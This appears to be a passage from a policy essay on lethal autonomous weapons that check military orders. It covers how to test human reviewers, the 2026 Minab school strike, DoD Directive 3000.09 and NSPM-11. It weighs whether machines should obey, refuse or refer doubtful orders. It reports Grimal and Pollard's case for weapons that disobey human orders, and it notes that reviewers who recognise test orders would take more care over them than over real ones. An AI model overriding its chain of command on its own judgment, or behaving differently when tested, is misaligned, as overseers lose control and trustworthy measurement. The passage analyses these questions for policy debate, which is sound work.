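The record of a referral should show the order, the evidence the reviewer saw, the machine's estimate, the answer with its reasons, the time of each step, and who overruled whom. An investigator can then tell whether the adviser overlooked the mattresses or was never shown them.

These records can't measure H because they contain the reviewer's opinion, not the correct answer. Test orders with known answers can measure it, as long as an approved test order could never reach a weapon. If advisers learned to spot the tests, they would take more care over them than over real orders, and the results would overstate how well they review real orders.

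The commander is harder to test because the test has to measure how well he reviews his own orders, and reviewing someone else's would not create the same conflict of interest. During an exercise, his staff would have to introduce an error into an order before he issued it, so that instructors could see whether he withdrew the order when the machine flagged it as doubtful.

If he caught 30 out of 100 such errors, his H would probably lie between 21% and 39%, above the 16% that makes him worth asking. Measuring his F takes far more cases, because small differences matter. An F of 2% gives him the narrow band in the example, but an F of 5% shrinks it to between 2.3% and 2.6%. Measuring an F of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 lawful orders, which are easy to find because nearly every real order is lawful.

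### The Minab school and time for review

A strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab shows why such a check is needed. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), it killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Two US officials said the military had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. The block also contains buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and a separate Just Security analysis describes those buildings as a lawful target.

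Investigators have not published their findings on the cause of the Iran school strike. Members of Congress were still demanding them in mid-July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The only accounts so far come from unnamed officials and sources, and they differ in emphasis. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error in wartime. In a July CNN report carried by KEYT, an official described failures going back years, with several layers of possible missteps.

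*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, in The New Arab, gives the account most relevant to referral. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If that is accurate, detecting a doubt was not enough, because staff could carry on without resolving it. A referral that held the strike would at least have required somebody to answer, but the outcome might have been the same, since a person in the same hurry could have quickly approved the strike.

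Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 made a similar point about speed, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Referral could give reviewers more time per case by sending them fewer cases. If a force handled 1,000 targets a day and the invented figures applied, the adviser would receive 109. Reviewing those at six minutes each would take about 11 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000.

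The saving is real only if the dangerous orders are among the 109. A machine relying on an outdated target file would give a strike based on that file a low p and carry it out without asking. It should therefore treat a long gap since the last check as a reason for doubt, even when nothing else looks wrong. This matters all the more because a strike based on wrong intelligence may still be lawful. Under the law, commanders are judged on what they knew, but they are also expected to take feasible precautions, including checking what a building is used for.

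### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

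The directive's policy section neither requires nor forbids weapons to check whether their orders are lawful. It places the duty to follow the law of war on the people who authorise, direct or operate them. Its closest equivalent to a referral rule applies when a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The weapon must then "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". That is a precedent for holding fire while asking, but the rule is meant to keep the weapon within the commander's intentions, and those may themselves be unlawful when an order is doubtful.

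Other provisions of the directive would affect how a force built and tested a referral system. Weapons must work against enemies who adapt, so testers would have to try flooding the reviewers with referrals. Operators must get clear feedback on the system's status, which would include seeing that an order is on hold. The technology must also be open to audit, which would include keeping a record of the reviewer's answer. But the directive covers only weapons, so it would apply to a drone that checked its own orders and perhaps not to software that checked the same orders in a planning office. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that counting the whole process as a weapon, from detecting a target to attacking it, would require a new definition.

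The wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what the Pentagon would do about those risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

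The memorandum says the update should ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It defines that chain as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A machine that asks someone in the chain about a doubtful order easily fits this language. A machine that refuses the order may also fit, but that depends on whether an unlawful order counts as an exercise of the chain's authority, which the memorandum does not settle.

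### Obey, refuse or refer

One position is that machines should not judge orders. People would check an order's legality before it reached the machine, and the machine would do as instructed. The memorandum doesn't bar machines from judging orders, but it requires that AI be steerable and controllable and that no company be able to prevent the use of a system on which troops depend. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A refusal that a vendor built in without government approval would be hard to reconcile with either the memorandum or Hegseth's order.

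The technical argument for this position is good if the machine is bad at judging orders. A machine that could not tell lawful orders from unlawful ones would give every order a p of 2%. The formula would then send all 1,000 orders to the commander and lower the total loss only from 200 to about 180. Small models that miss most legal constraints may be nearly this bad. With a d′ of 2, however, the machine and its two reviewers cut the loss to 88, so a force that ignored the machine's warnings would give up a large benefit. Replacing a human drone operator with a machine that always obeys also removes someone who has a legal duty to refuse a patently illegal order.

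Grimal and Pollard argue that machines should be able to refuse orders. They compare such a machine to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which takes over to correct a pilot's error, and propose "robot rules of engagement" that would require several stages of verification before the machine disobeyed an order. They also ask whether the duty to take all feasible precautions might require commanders to use AI to question human decisions. The aircraft comparison is weaker than it looks because no instrument can measure when civilian harm becomes excessive in the way that instruments can measure when a wing is about to stall. The rules would also differ between allies. According to Grimal and Pollard, a US soldier may disobey only when an act is clearly unlawful, whereas German practice requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose.

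The cost example gives some support for refusal, because an adviser who misses a fifth of unlawful orders is a poor safeguard against the most suspicious ones. But about half of the 13 orders the machine refuses are lawful, and a commander who found this out would probably switch the function off.

The third position is that machines should only refer doubtful orders, never refuse them. This fits *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. In the example, sending those 13 orders to the adviser as well would raise the number of unlawful orders carried out from 5.6 to 6.9 and cut the number of lawful orders refused from 18.8 to 12.7. The total loss would rise from 88 to 96. That is a small increase for leaving every refusal to a person, though it would be larger if killing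 civilians counted as more than ten times as bad as forgoing a lawful strike, as it probably should.

The second and third positions differ less in practice than they seem to. A machine that may only refer an order, but holds fire until someone replies, has refused the order if the reply never comes. Letting a named officer overrule a machine's refusal in effect makes that refusal a referral. The important choices are who may release a held order, whether that can be the person who issued it, and what happens when nobody answers.
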